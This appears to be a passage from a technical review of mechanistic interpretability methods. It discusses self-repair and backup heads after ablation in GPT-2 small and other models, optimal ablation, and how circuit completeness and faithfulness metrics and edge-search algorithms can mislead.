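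Of the 81 units, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, which oppose the signal, and positive for 16, which reinforce it. Ahmad and colleagues then measured the contributions at +0.5 and −0.5, which they had not used to fit the lines. The lines explained 65 percent of the variance in Mistral and 80 to 91 percent in the other three models.

The weights provide some independent support. A unit's slope tended to be steeper when its input weights aligned more closely with the direction a verdict neuron writes to the residual stream (rank correlation 0.55 to 0.82, depending on the model). Since ablation doesn't change the weights, this suggests that the connection existed beforehand. But the alignment doesn't predict whether a unit opposes or reinforces the signal, and it correlates with the unit's contribution to the intact run about as strongly as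 with the slope.

A second test used indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Ahmad and colleagues paired sentences with the two names swapped and applied the doses to name movers 9.6 and 9.9 together. Of the ten heads they examined in the two later layers, seven followed the line, all with negative slopes.

| Head | Role | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −0.886 |
| 11.2 | backup | −0.127 |
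| 10.2 | backup | −0.084 |
| 11.6 | listed as a backup, but not one of the eight that Wang and colleagues documented | −0.058 |
| 10.0 | name mover | −0.055 |
| 11.9 | backup | −0.018 |
| 10.10 | backup | −0.018 |

Head 10.7 had the largest slope, more than three times the combined slope of the four documented backups, which agrees with the evidence that it suppresses whatever name the name movers write. Two other documented backups, heads 10.1 and 10.6, had slopes too close to zero to detect. The remaining head, negative name mover 11.10, had a curved response, which became linear when the researchers also applied the doses to head 10.7. Head 11.10 had therefore apparently been responding to the name movers largely through 10.7.

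The results for the weaker heads depend on whether the fit includes the intact measurement. When Ahmad and colleagues left it out, two of the later heads no longer had reliable slopes, and a head in layer 8 gained a reliable slope even though the intervention cannot affect it.

### Whether self-repair is released opposition

The measurements at intermediate doses are evidence against a switch that flips at the same dose on every prompt, but they don't establish that the response is a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues found that a curve through the three fitted points predicted the half-doses with about a sixth of the line's squared error, and they acknowledge that their test cannot select the line over other smooth curves. For the Gemma 2 neuron they feature, the contribution to true statements in the intact model was −1.42, but the line gives −1.06.

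Averaging also limits what the line can show about a single prompt. If a unit switched abruptly at a different dose on each prompt, with the switching points evenly spread between +1 and −1, its average response would still be exactly a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues fitted averages over hundreds of pairs, so a plot of individual pairs would be a stronger test of proportional response.

A negative slope doesn't rule out backup either. A unit with own = 1 and $\gamma$ = −1 contributes nothing in the intact run and 1 once the signal is gone. This is what a backup does, except that the contribution grows gradually as the signal is reduced. A unit with the same slope but own = 0 contributes −1 and then 0, which is erasure. Some of the 52 units with negative slopes supported the correct verdict before any intervention. One in Mistral had an own term of 0.302 and a slope of −0.083, so its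 fitted contribution to the intact run was +0.219. The description of all 52 as standing opposition therefore fits their response to the verdict neurons' signal, but not always their overall effect on the verdict.

The verdict neurons' signal also does not account for most of what these units do. Among the units for which Ahmad and colleagues could calculate the share, a median of 39 percent of the intact contribution came through the slope. The strongest opposing neuron in Qwen2.5 has an own term of about −1.79 and a slope of −1.16. Removing the signal would therefore reduce its opposition from 2.95 to 1.79, and the neuron would still oppose the correct verdict if the signal were fully reversed.

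That neuron does support the correct verdict, but only at doses beyond −1. Ahmad and colleagues compared predicted and observed changes of sign for 53 units, and 32 of the changes occurred beyond −1. The response also levels off there. Only 10 of the 68 units stayed on their lines past full reversal, so the line predicts poorly in the range where zero ablation often falls.

Effect sizes also vary. In Llama 3, 18 of 20 units had reliable slopes, but the steepest was only −0.032, while the model's average margin was about 3.9. A reliable slope there shows that a unit responds, but it is little evidence of how much of the lost margin the unit restores.

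The evidence for released opposition as a general account of self-repair is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Outside GPT-2 small, it comes from one task with a one-word answer at one position. Opposing units may also predominate because the units were chosen for their legible vocabulary, and Ahmad and colleagues say that the ratio of 52 to 16 is specific to this selection. They also accept that some components could be inactive until an ablation and then switch on. Released opposition is well supported for head 10.7 and for many of the neurons they tested, but it is still unclear whether it explains most self-repair.

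### Removing the name movers one at a time

Gong and colleagues varied the amount they ablated differently, by removing progressively more of GPT-2 small's three name movers. The response of the eight documented backup heads grew with each additional name mover removed, and so did the response of the heads that CoAx selected. The response of randomly chosen heads stayed flat.

This is evidence against the idea that all backups switch on only after the last name mover is ablated. It doesn't distinguish a proportional response from switching, because if different backups switched on after the loss of one, two or three name movers, their combined response would also grow step by step. The number of name movers ablated is also a coarse measure of dose, since head 9.9 contributes much more to the answer than head 9.6 does.

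A more informative experiment would reduce the outputs of all three name movers by the same fraction, in small steps, and plot each backup's contribution separately on individual prompts. A sudden rise at some fraction would indicate switching, while a steady rise from the first step would indicate that the name movers were already suppressing the backup's contribution in the intact run.

### The replacement value as a source of error

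The dose formula shows how much an ablation's result can depend on an arbitrary number, but it requires matched pairs and a signal with two opposite values. For most components, a researcher has neither and must pick a single replacement value.

The replacement value affects how well ablation finds backups. In measurements by Gong and colleagues, single ablation located GPT-2 small's documented backups best with means and worst with zeros, while resampling fell in between with a ROC-AUC of 0.691. All three did far worse than CoAx with any of these replacements, so choosing a better value doesn't substitute for removing the name movers first.

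Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can damage the output. Deletion removes the information the component carried, and spoofing adds false information. If a researcher replaces a name mover's output with its output on a sentence about Anna, the model loses "Mary" (deletion) and receives "Anna" (spoofing). The measured effect includes both, but only deletion reflects what the component was doing.

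Their remedy is to choose the constant that does the least harm. Let $M(x)$ be the intact model's output on input $x$, and $M(x, a)$ its output when the component has the value $a$ instead. The replacement is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(M(x, a), M(x))\big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two outputs, such as the KL divergence. The same constant applies to every input, so it carries no information about any particular one. In practice, Li and Janson start from the component's mean and adjust it by gradient descent.

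No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower average loss than the best constant. Zero and the mean are constants, and resampling from the whole task averages the loss over constants. If four equally likely replacements give losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, resampling gives an average loss of 0.5, while the best constant gives 0.2 or less.

### What optimal ablation changes

Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small one at a time on indirect object identification. As a standard of comparison, they replaced each component's output with its output on the same sentence with three unrelated names swapped in, which leaves most of the input unchanged.

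| Replacement | Rank correlation with the matched sentences | Optimal ablation's loss as a share of this method's (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 18% |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 100% |
| Matched sentence | 1 | 89% |

For the median component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as replacing its output with the best constant. Li and Janson attribute the whole excess to spoofing, but some of it could reflect self-repair. The best constant is optimized with all the later components running, so it may be a value that they can compensate for especially well.

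Optimal ablation therefore corrects for spoofing, which makes a component look too important, but not for self-repair, which makes it look less important than its contribution to the intact run. Since the optimal constant never gives a higher loss than zero, mean or resample ablation, it cannot raise an estimate that self-repair has lowered. If a perfect backup reduces a head's measured importance to zero under mean ablation, optimal ablation will also give zero. With zero ablation, the two errors can partly cancel, so removing only the spoofing may leave the estimate further from the direct effect.

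This follows from Li and Janson's question of how well the model could have performed without the component. Any help that later components can provide counts as part of that performance. The constant itself may even improve performance. It can't depend on the input, but if every prompt in a task had the same answer, it could supply that answer.

The same concern applies when Li and Janson ablate everything outside a circuit and train the constants for all the excluded components together. With 1,000 connections kept, their circuits for indirect object identification had a loss 32 percent lower than with values from matched sentences, 62 percent lower than with means and 88 percent lower than with resampling. They conclude that small circuits explain more of the behaviour than earlier methods suggested. The loss could also be lower because the trained constants help any circuit perform the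 task.

They support their interpretation with circuits that other researchers had worked out by hand. For indirect object identification, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a loss only 29 percent below that of the manual circuit of the same size. Under the other methods, automatically selected circuits had losses 84 to 85 percent below the manual circuit's, even with fewer connections. This favours optimal ablation if the manual circuits are close to correct, but a method that improves every circuit could also narrow the gap.

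A test on factual recall is less open to this objection. In a denoising experiment, Li and Janson removed the subject of a factual prompt, such as the Eiffel Tower, from the input to GPT-2 XL and then restored selected layers. The standard method hides the subject by adding random noise, but they replaced the subject with a trained constant. The probability of the correct answer fell from 30.6 percent to 12.3 percent with noise and to 8.7 percent with the constant, so the constant apparently left less information about the subject. The constant also gave a sharper contrast between the layers that mattered and those that didn't. Restoring five attention layers near the end, at the last position, recovered 42.6 percent of the lost probability with the constant, compared with a peak of 20.2 percent with noise. Layers in the middle recovered an average of 1.7 percent with the constant and 7.0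 percent with noise.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, on which Edin and colleagues tested GIM, later adopted a simplified version of Li and Janson's method. *MIB* (2025) describes training a constant for each component separately, for up to 1,000 steps, before the circuit search. Li and Janson instead train the constants during the search, because the best value for one component depends on which others are missing. The difference matters most when components back each other up, because a constant that does little harm while a backup is intact may do much more once the backup is removed. The benchmark also trains its constants to predict the task's text rather than to match the intact model's output, so a constant can score well by correcting the model's mistakes.

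## What the corrections mean for claims that a circuit is complete

A researcher who publishes a circuit usually claims that its components account for a behaviour and that readers can ignore the rest of the model. Self-repair makes this claim ambiguous, because a circuit without the backup heads can fully account for GPT-2 small's behaviour in the intact run and still fail to predict what the model does after the name movers are ablated.

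### Two tests and a two-branch model

Wang and colleagues test these claims separately. Let $M$ be the full model and $C$ the circuit. Let $F(C)$ be the average margin when the components in $C$ run normally and the researcher ablates the rest. A circuit is faithful if

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

is small. It is complete if, for every subset $K$ of the circuit,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

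is small, where $\setminus K$ means that the researcher has also ablated $K$. Faithfulness is therefore the special case in which $K$ is empty.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that has two identical branches, $C_1$ and $C_2$, either of which can produce the answer. Suppose the margin is 3 if at least one branch works and 0 otherwise, and that a researcher has found only $C_1$.

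| Removed from both | Margin of the circuit ($C_1$ only) | Margin of the full model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| $C_1$ | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The circuit is perfectly faithful but as incomplete as a circuit can be in this model. A circuit with both branches would match the model in every case.

The full model always passes both tests, so Wang and colleagues added a third, minimality, to exclude unnecessary components. It requires that for each component $v$, the circuit contains some set $K$ whose removal leaves the margin substantially sensitive to then removing $v$. Removing a component of $C_1$ alone has little effect because $C_2$ compensates, but the component passes the test because removing it after $C_2$ has a substantial effect. Minimality therefore allows for backup, whereas a rule that every component must matter when ablated alone would exclude both branches.

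### The original results for GPT-2 small

In 2022, Wang and colleagues found that their circuit of 26 heads reproduced 87 percent of the full model's margin of 3.56, a difference of 0.46. They couldn't test completeness on all of the roughly 67 million subsets of these heads, so they chose subsets in three ways. Removing ten random subsets, or each whole class of heads, gave small differences between circuit and model. But when they built ten subsets one head at a time, each time choosing the head that most increased the difference, they found differences of up to 3.09.

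They also tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads, the negative name movers and some of the other heads. It came within 0.1 of the full model's margin, so it was more faithful than the 26-head circuit. But it was incomplete, because when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads from both the model and the circuit, the model did much better. The greedy search found similarly large differences between the model and each of the two circuits.

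Adding the backups therefore made the circuit better at predicting the effects of removals a researcher would naturally try, such as ablating all the name movers, but not the effects of the worst cases. The greedy search found sets that mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues couldn't interpret most of these sets. The circuit failed its hardest completeness test when they published it, but later researchers have often used it as ground truth.

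### Completing the circuit

Gong and colleagues returned to this question in 2026 with a narrower test. They removed only one set, the three name movers $S$, and compared how far the margin fell in the circuit and in the full model:

$$D(C) = \big|\,[F(M) - F(M \setminus S)] - [F(C) - F(C \setminus S)]\,\big|$$

They started from an incomplete primary circuit and added eight heads chosen in different ways. The table lists these scores alongside the results of Gong and colleagues' freezing test and their comparison with the documented knockout, which ablates the documented backups along with the name movers.

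| Circuit | Incompleteness | Loss from freezing the eight heads | Distance from the documented knockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary circuit | 0.47 | – | – |
| Documented circuit, including its eight backups | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Primary circuit and CoAx's eight heads | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Primary circuit and the eight heads with the largest effect once the name movers are gone | 0.18 | 0.03 | 1.71 |
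| Primary circuit and eight random heads | 0.50 | 0.27 | 1.24 |

The heads with the largest effect after the name movers are removed give the best completeness score, but they look least like backups. Freezing them barely reduces the margin, so their response to the removal contributes little to it. Ablating them reproduces the documented knockout less well than ablating random heads, and it disturbs the model's output on unrelated text more than three times as much as ablating CoAx's heads (KL divergence of 0.47 versus 0.14).

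Heads that do little repair can still make a circuit score as more complete, because Gong and colleagues' incompleteness score compares only how much the margin drops in the circuit and in the full model. Suppose that removing the name movers lowers the full model's margin from 2.5 to 2.2. A circuit whose margin falls from 2.5 to 2.2 because a backup takes over has an incompleteness of 0. So does a circuit whose margin falls from 1.0 to 0.7 because it contains heads that make the name movers less effective in the first place. Wang and colleagues' score compares the margins after the removal, so it would be 0 for the first circuit and 1.5 for the second. Gong and colleagues also average over prompts before comparing the drops, so a circuit whose margin falls too far on some prompts and not far enough on others can score well.

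The documented circuit scores worse than the one with CoAx's heads, only four of which are documented backups. CoAx could have found real backups that Wang and colleagues missed, which is plausible because half of the margin survives the removal of all eleven known heads. The result could also be another effect of reducing the comparison to one number. The differences between 0.30, 0.24 and 0.18 are also not large, given that scores varied by about 0.03 between samples of prompts. Gong and colleagues conclude that matching the model's response and identifying the right heads are complementary criteria. Without support from a knockout or freezing experiment, a low score is weak evidence that a circuit contains the right backups.

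Only GPT-2 small has a list of documented backup heads to compare CoAx's choices with. In five of the eight other models where Gong and colleagues used induction heads as the primary set, also ablating CoAx's choices did more damage than also ablating the model's next-strongest induction heads. Choosing the next-strongest heads, a simple rule based on what heads do in the intact model, was therefore nearly as good.

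### How automatic searches lose a branch

Automatic searches now find most circuits by deciding which connections (edges) between components to keep. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trace the incompleteness of these circuits to how several edges combine at the component that receives them. They add ADDER gates, where each input contributes separately, to the AND and OR gates described earlier.

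Circuit searches based on noising can miss inputs to OR gates, and which inputs they miss depends on the algorithm. ACDC, a greedy method from 2023, removes edges one at a time and discards any whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold. Suppose an OR gate has inputs A and B. If ACDC tests A first, the output doesn't change because B still works, so it discards A. Removing B then makes the output collapse, so it keeps B. If it had tested B first, it would have kept A instead. Edge attribution patching estimates each edge's effect with all the others intact, so it gives both inputs a score near zero and may keep neither. Edge Pruning, which learns which edges to keep by optimization, needs one input to match the model's output, but its objective also favors small circuits, which pushes it to drop the other.

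Chen and colleagues confirmed this in a one-layer transformer built to contain each kind of gate. With noising, all three methods found both inputs of the AND and ADDER gates. With denoising, they found both inputs of the OR and ADDER gates, but at most one input of the AND gate.

Their remedy is to run both kinds of intervention and combine the results:

- In ACDC, add an edge's noising and denoising effects, and compare the sum with the threshold.
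- In edge attribution patching, add the gradient estimates from the original and corrupted runs.
- In Edge Pruning, learn a separate set of weights for each intervention and average them, because optimizing both together can make the gradients interfere.

Comparing the separate searches also shows which type of gate each edge belongs to. An edge that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate, one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that both find belongs to an ADDER gate. This works only if the two circuits are about the same size. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will contain ADDER edges that the smaller denoising circuit leaves out, and these will be misclassified as AND edges.

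In GPT-2 small, the classification broadly agreed with what Wang and colleagues had found about the heads. OR gates mostly received edges from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, while AND gates mostly combined input from heads with different functions.

Chen and colleagues tested the combined searches on indirect object identification, date ranges and grammatical agreement, using circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a circuit found by a combined search did more damage than removing a noising circuit of the same size, especially with edge attribution patching. The combined searches also gave more consistent results across 30 random seeds. Two 1,000-edge circuits for indirect object identification differed by about 22 fewer edges with ACDC, 5 fewer with edge attribution patching and 90 fewer with Edge Pruning. Alternative branches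 are therefore one likely reason when repeated searches return different but equally faithful circuits.

Faithfulness hardly changed, except with edge attribution patching, where it improved. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show directly that their circuits are better. But once a circuit includes one input to an OR gate, adding the others doesn't increase faithfulness, so a gain was unlikely.

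A more serious limitation is that an OR gate is only one kind of redundancy. Both of its inputs are active in the intact run, but a dormant backup contributes nothing until the primary component fails, so neither noising nor denoising the backup has any effect. Combining noising and denoising searches can recover a parallel branch, but finding a fully dormant backup still requires removing the primary component first.

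### Removing the whole circuit

Chen and colleagues measure completeness by removing the entire circuit from the model and recording how much the output changes. A larger change counts as greater completeness. This method avoids searching through subsets, but it isn't equivalent to Wang and colleagues' test.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating GPT-2 small's 26 circuit heads lowered the margin by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the circuit alone lowered the margin more on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few extreme prompts don't explain the result. By Chen and colleagues' measure, the extra drop of 1.07 would make the circuit look more complete. In Wang and colleagues' test, it counts as incompleteness. When $K$ is the whole circuit, that test compares a model with no working heads to one that still has the other 118 heads. Those heads push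 the model towards the wrong name, which an account of the 26 circuit heads alone does not predict.

Removing the whole proposed circuit can also hide a backup, because the backup may depend on earlier parts of that circuit. Suppose a researcher has found GPT-2 small's name movers and S-inhibition heads, but not the backup heads. Removing only the name movers barely lowers the margin, which shows that the circuit is incomplete. Removing the S-inhibition heads as well also removes the signal that steers the backups towards "Mary", so the margin may collapse and the circuit may appear complete. In their search, Chen and colleagues found edges from several S-inhibition heads to a backup head, which fits this dependence.

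The same problem affects searches for a second circuit. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes circuits that distinguish living from non-living things in four models. In each model, the researchers took the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85, removed its edges and ran the same gradient-based search on what remained. The circuits they recovered had a faithfulness near zero. They conclude that there is no strong, compact backup circuit under this procedure, but note that finding one might require a different objective, other prompts or a much larger set of edges.

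That claim is carefully limited, but the search could also miss a backup that shares its early stages with the original circuit. Repeating the search with only the last stage ablated would test for such a backup.

### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

Faithfulness is easier to measure than completeness, but it also depends on the ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that a researcher has to make:

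- how finely to divide the model;
- whether to ablate whole components, single edges or complete paths;
- which replacement value to use;
- which token positions to ablate;
- whether to damage an intact run or repair a corrupted one;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

Miller and colleagues then retested the indirect object identification circuit. Wang and colleagues had obtained 87 percent by mean-ablating whole heads, keeping the circuit's heads intact only at the positions where the circuit uses them. Ablating edges instead gave much higher scores. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was not statistically significant for edges. Ablating edges at specific positions, which best matches Wang and colleagues' claim, gave a median well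 above 100 percent. Some other combinations gave scores below 0, meaning that the circuit ranked the wrong name above the correct one.

Smaller decisions also affected the score. It rose with the number of sentences used to calculate the means, and it was higher when the repeated name came first. It was also higher when Miller and colleagues calculated a percentage for each prompt before averaging, instead of dividing one average margin by another. Scores on individual prompts varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit could therefore match the model on average but fail to match it on many sentences.

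A compiled Tracr network shows why there may be no correct setting. The network calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation preserves that information, so the edge isn't part of the circuit, but zero ablation destroys it, which makes the edge essential. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three search algorithms they tested recovered the circuit perfectly. They conclude that the ablation partly determines the task a circuit has to perform.

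Later benchmark work has standardized the calculation. *MIB* describes earlier definitions of faithfulness as often ad hoc. Its formula, which *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) also gives, is

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m$ is the margin and $\emptyset$ is the empty circuit, with every component ablated. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers none of the model's performance, and 1 means that it recovers all of it.

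Vaidyanathan and colleagues' knockouts show the effect of subtracting the empty circuit. Counting only heads, the denominator is 3.68. Ablating everything outside the circuit reduces performance by 1.44, so the circuit has an $f$ of (3.68 − 1.44)/3.68, or 0.61. With the circuit ablated instead, the 118 other heads have an $f$ of (3.68 − 4.75)/3.68, or −0.29. If the contributions of the two groups were additive, these values would sum to 1, but they sum to 0.32. The missing 0.68 is the interaction between the circuit and the rest of the model, so even a carefully normalized score does not divide the behaviour between them.

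The benchmark's standardization makes methods comparable, but neither of its two scores measures completeness. Adding a dormant backup makes a circuit larger without raising $f$. Both scores average over circuit sizes, so ranking such a backup early tends to give a worse score than ranking it last.

### Whether searches find the right parts anyway

Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair is not too serious a problem for circuit discovery, which only has to decide whether a component is important, not measure its exact effect. Importance is heavy-tailed, with a few components having very large effects and most having almost none. Since repair on general text is usually partial, even a large proportional reduction in measured effect will rarely change which components stand out.

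The argument works well for components far above the threshold. Suppose a researcher keeps every component with a measured effect of at least 0.05. A component with a direct effect of 1.0 would still measure 0.3 if later components repaired 70 percent of it. But with the same repair, a component with a direct effect of 0.12 would measure 0.036 and be dropped, while one with an unrepaired effect of 0.08 would be kept. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that borderline components can end up on the wrong side of the threshold if repair differs between them.

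On a narrow task, self-repair may fully compensate for an ablated head, or even overcompensate. In indirect object identification, a noising search would probably keep name mover 9.9, which still ranks 12th of 144, but a search for heads that support the answer would discard name mover 9.6, which ranks 142nd.

The MLP layers in the same task show more clearly that individually small effects can add up to something the model needs. In early tests, Wang and colleagues could ablate any single MLP layer except the first and the model still performed well. When they ablated all the MLP layers after the first together, it could no longer perform the task. This doesn't establish that the layers back each other up, because such a large ablation may have disrupted far more than this behaviour.

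Some of this redundancy may come from the narrowness of the tasks. Wang and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, but consider redundancy more likely on a small subset of a model's training text. Rushing and Nanda report that GPT-2 small's backup heads also move names on more general text. A head that is nearly dormant in one task may therefore be regularly active in others, and testing a wider range of prompts could identify it as a candidate without any ablation.

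The heavy tail doesn't help detect a fully dormant backup, whose measured effect is zero from the start rather than a large effect that repair has reduced. Rushing and Nanda's argument therefore supports the claim that a circuit contains most of what matters in the intact run, but not that it is complete.

### What a paper should state

Miller and colleagues recommend that researchers describe their ablation precisely and consider which task they expect the circuit to perform. For example, zero ablation suits a study of what makes GPT-2 small output a name at all, while mean ablation suits a study of what makes it output one name rather than another.

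Because of self-repair, a paper also needs to state whether its claim covers the intact model or a damaged one, and how the rest of the model could change during the test. The table applies this to the original circuit in GPT-2 small.

| What to state | The original indirect object identification circuit |
|---|---|
| Intact behaviour | the circuit reproduces 87 percent of the average margin |
| Behaviour under damage | the circuit stays close to the model for random subsets and whole classes, but differs by up to 3.09 for greedily chosen sets |
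| Ablation | means over sentences with three unrelated names, calculated separately for each template, with the circuit's heads intact only at their specified positions |
| What was frozen | nothing: the MLP layers and normalization scales responded freely |
| Joint removals | ten random subsets, every class of heads and ten greedily chosen sets |

Such a description should also give the range of scores on individual prompts, because the average can be 87 percent even when the match is poor on many of them.

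A report that no backups were found needs the same detail. If the margin falls to zero when the three name movers are ablated together and everything else is allowed to respond, that is evidence against a backup for those heads. Ablating each head separately and finding no others that matter doesn't provide such evidence, because a perfect backup would produce the same result.
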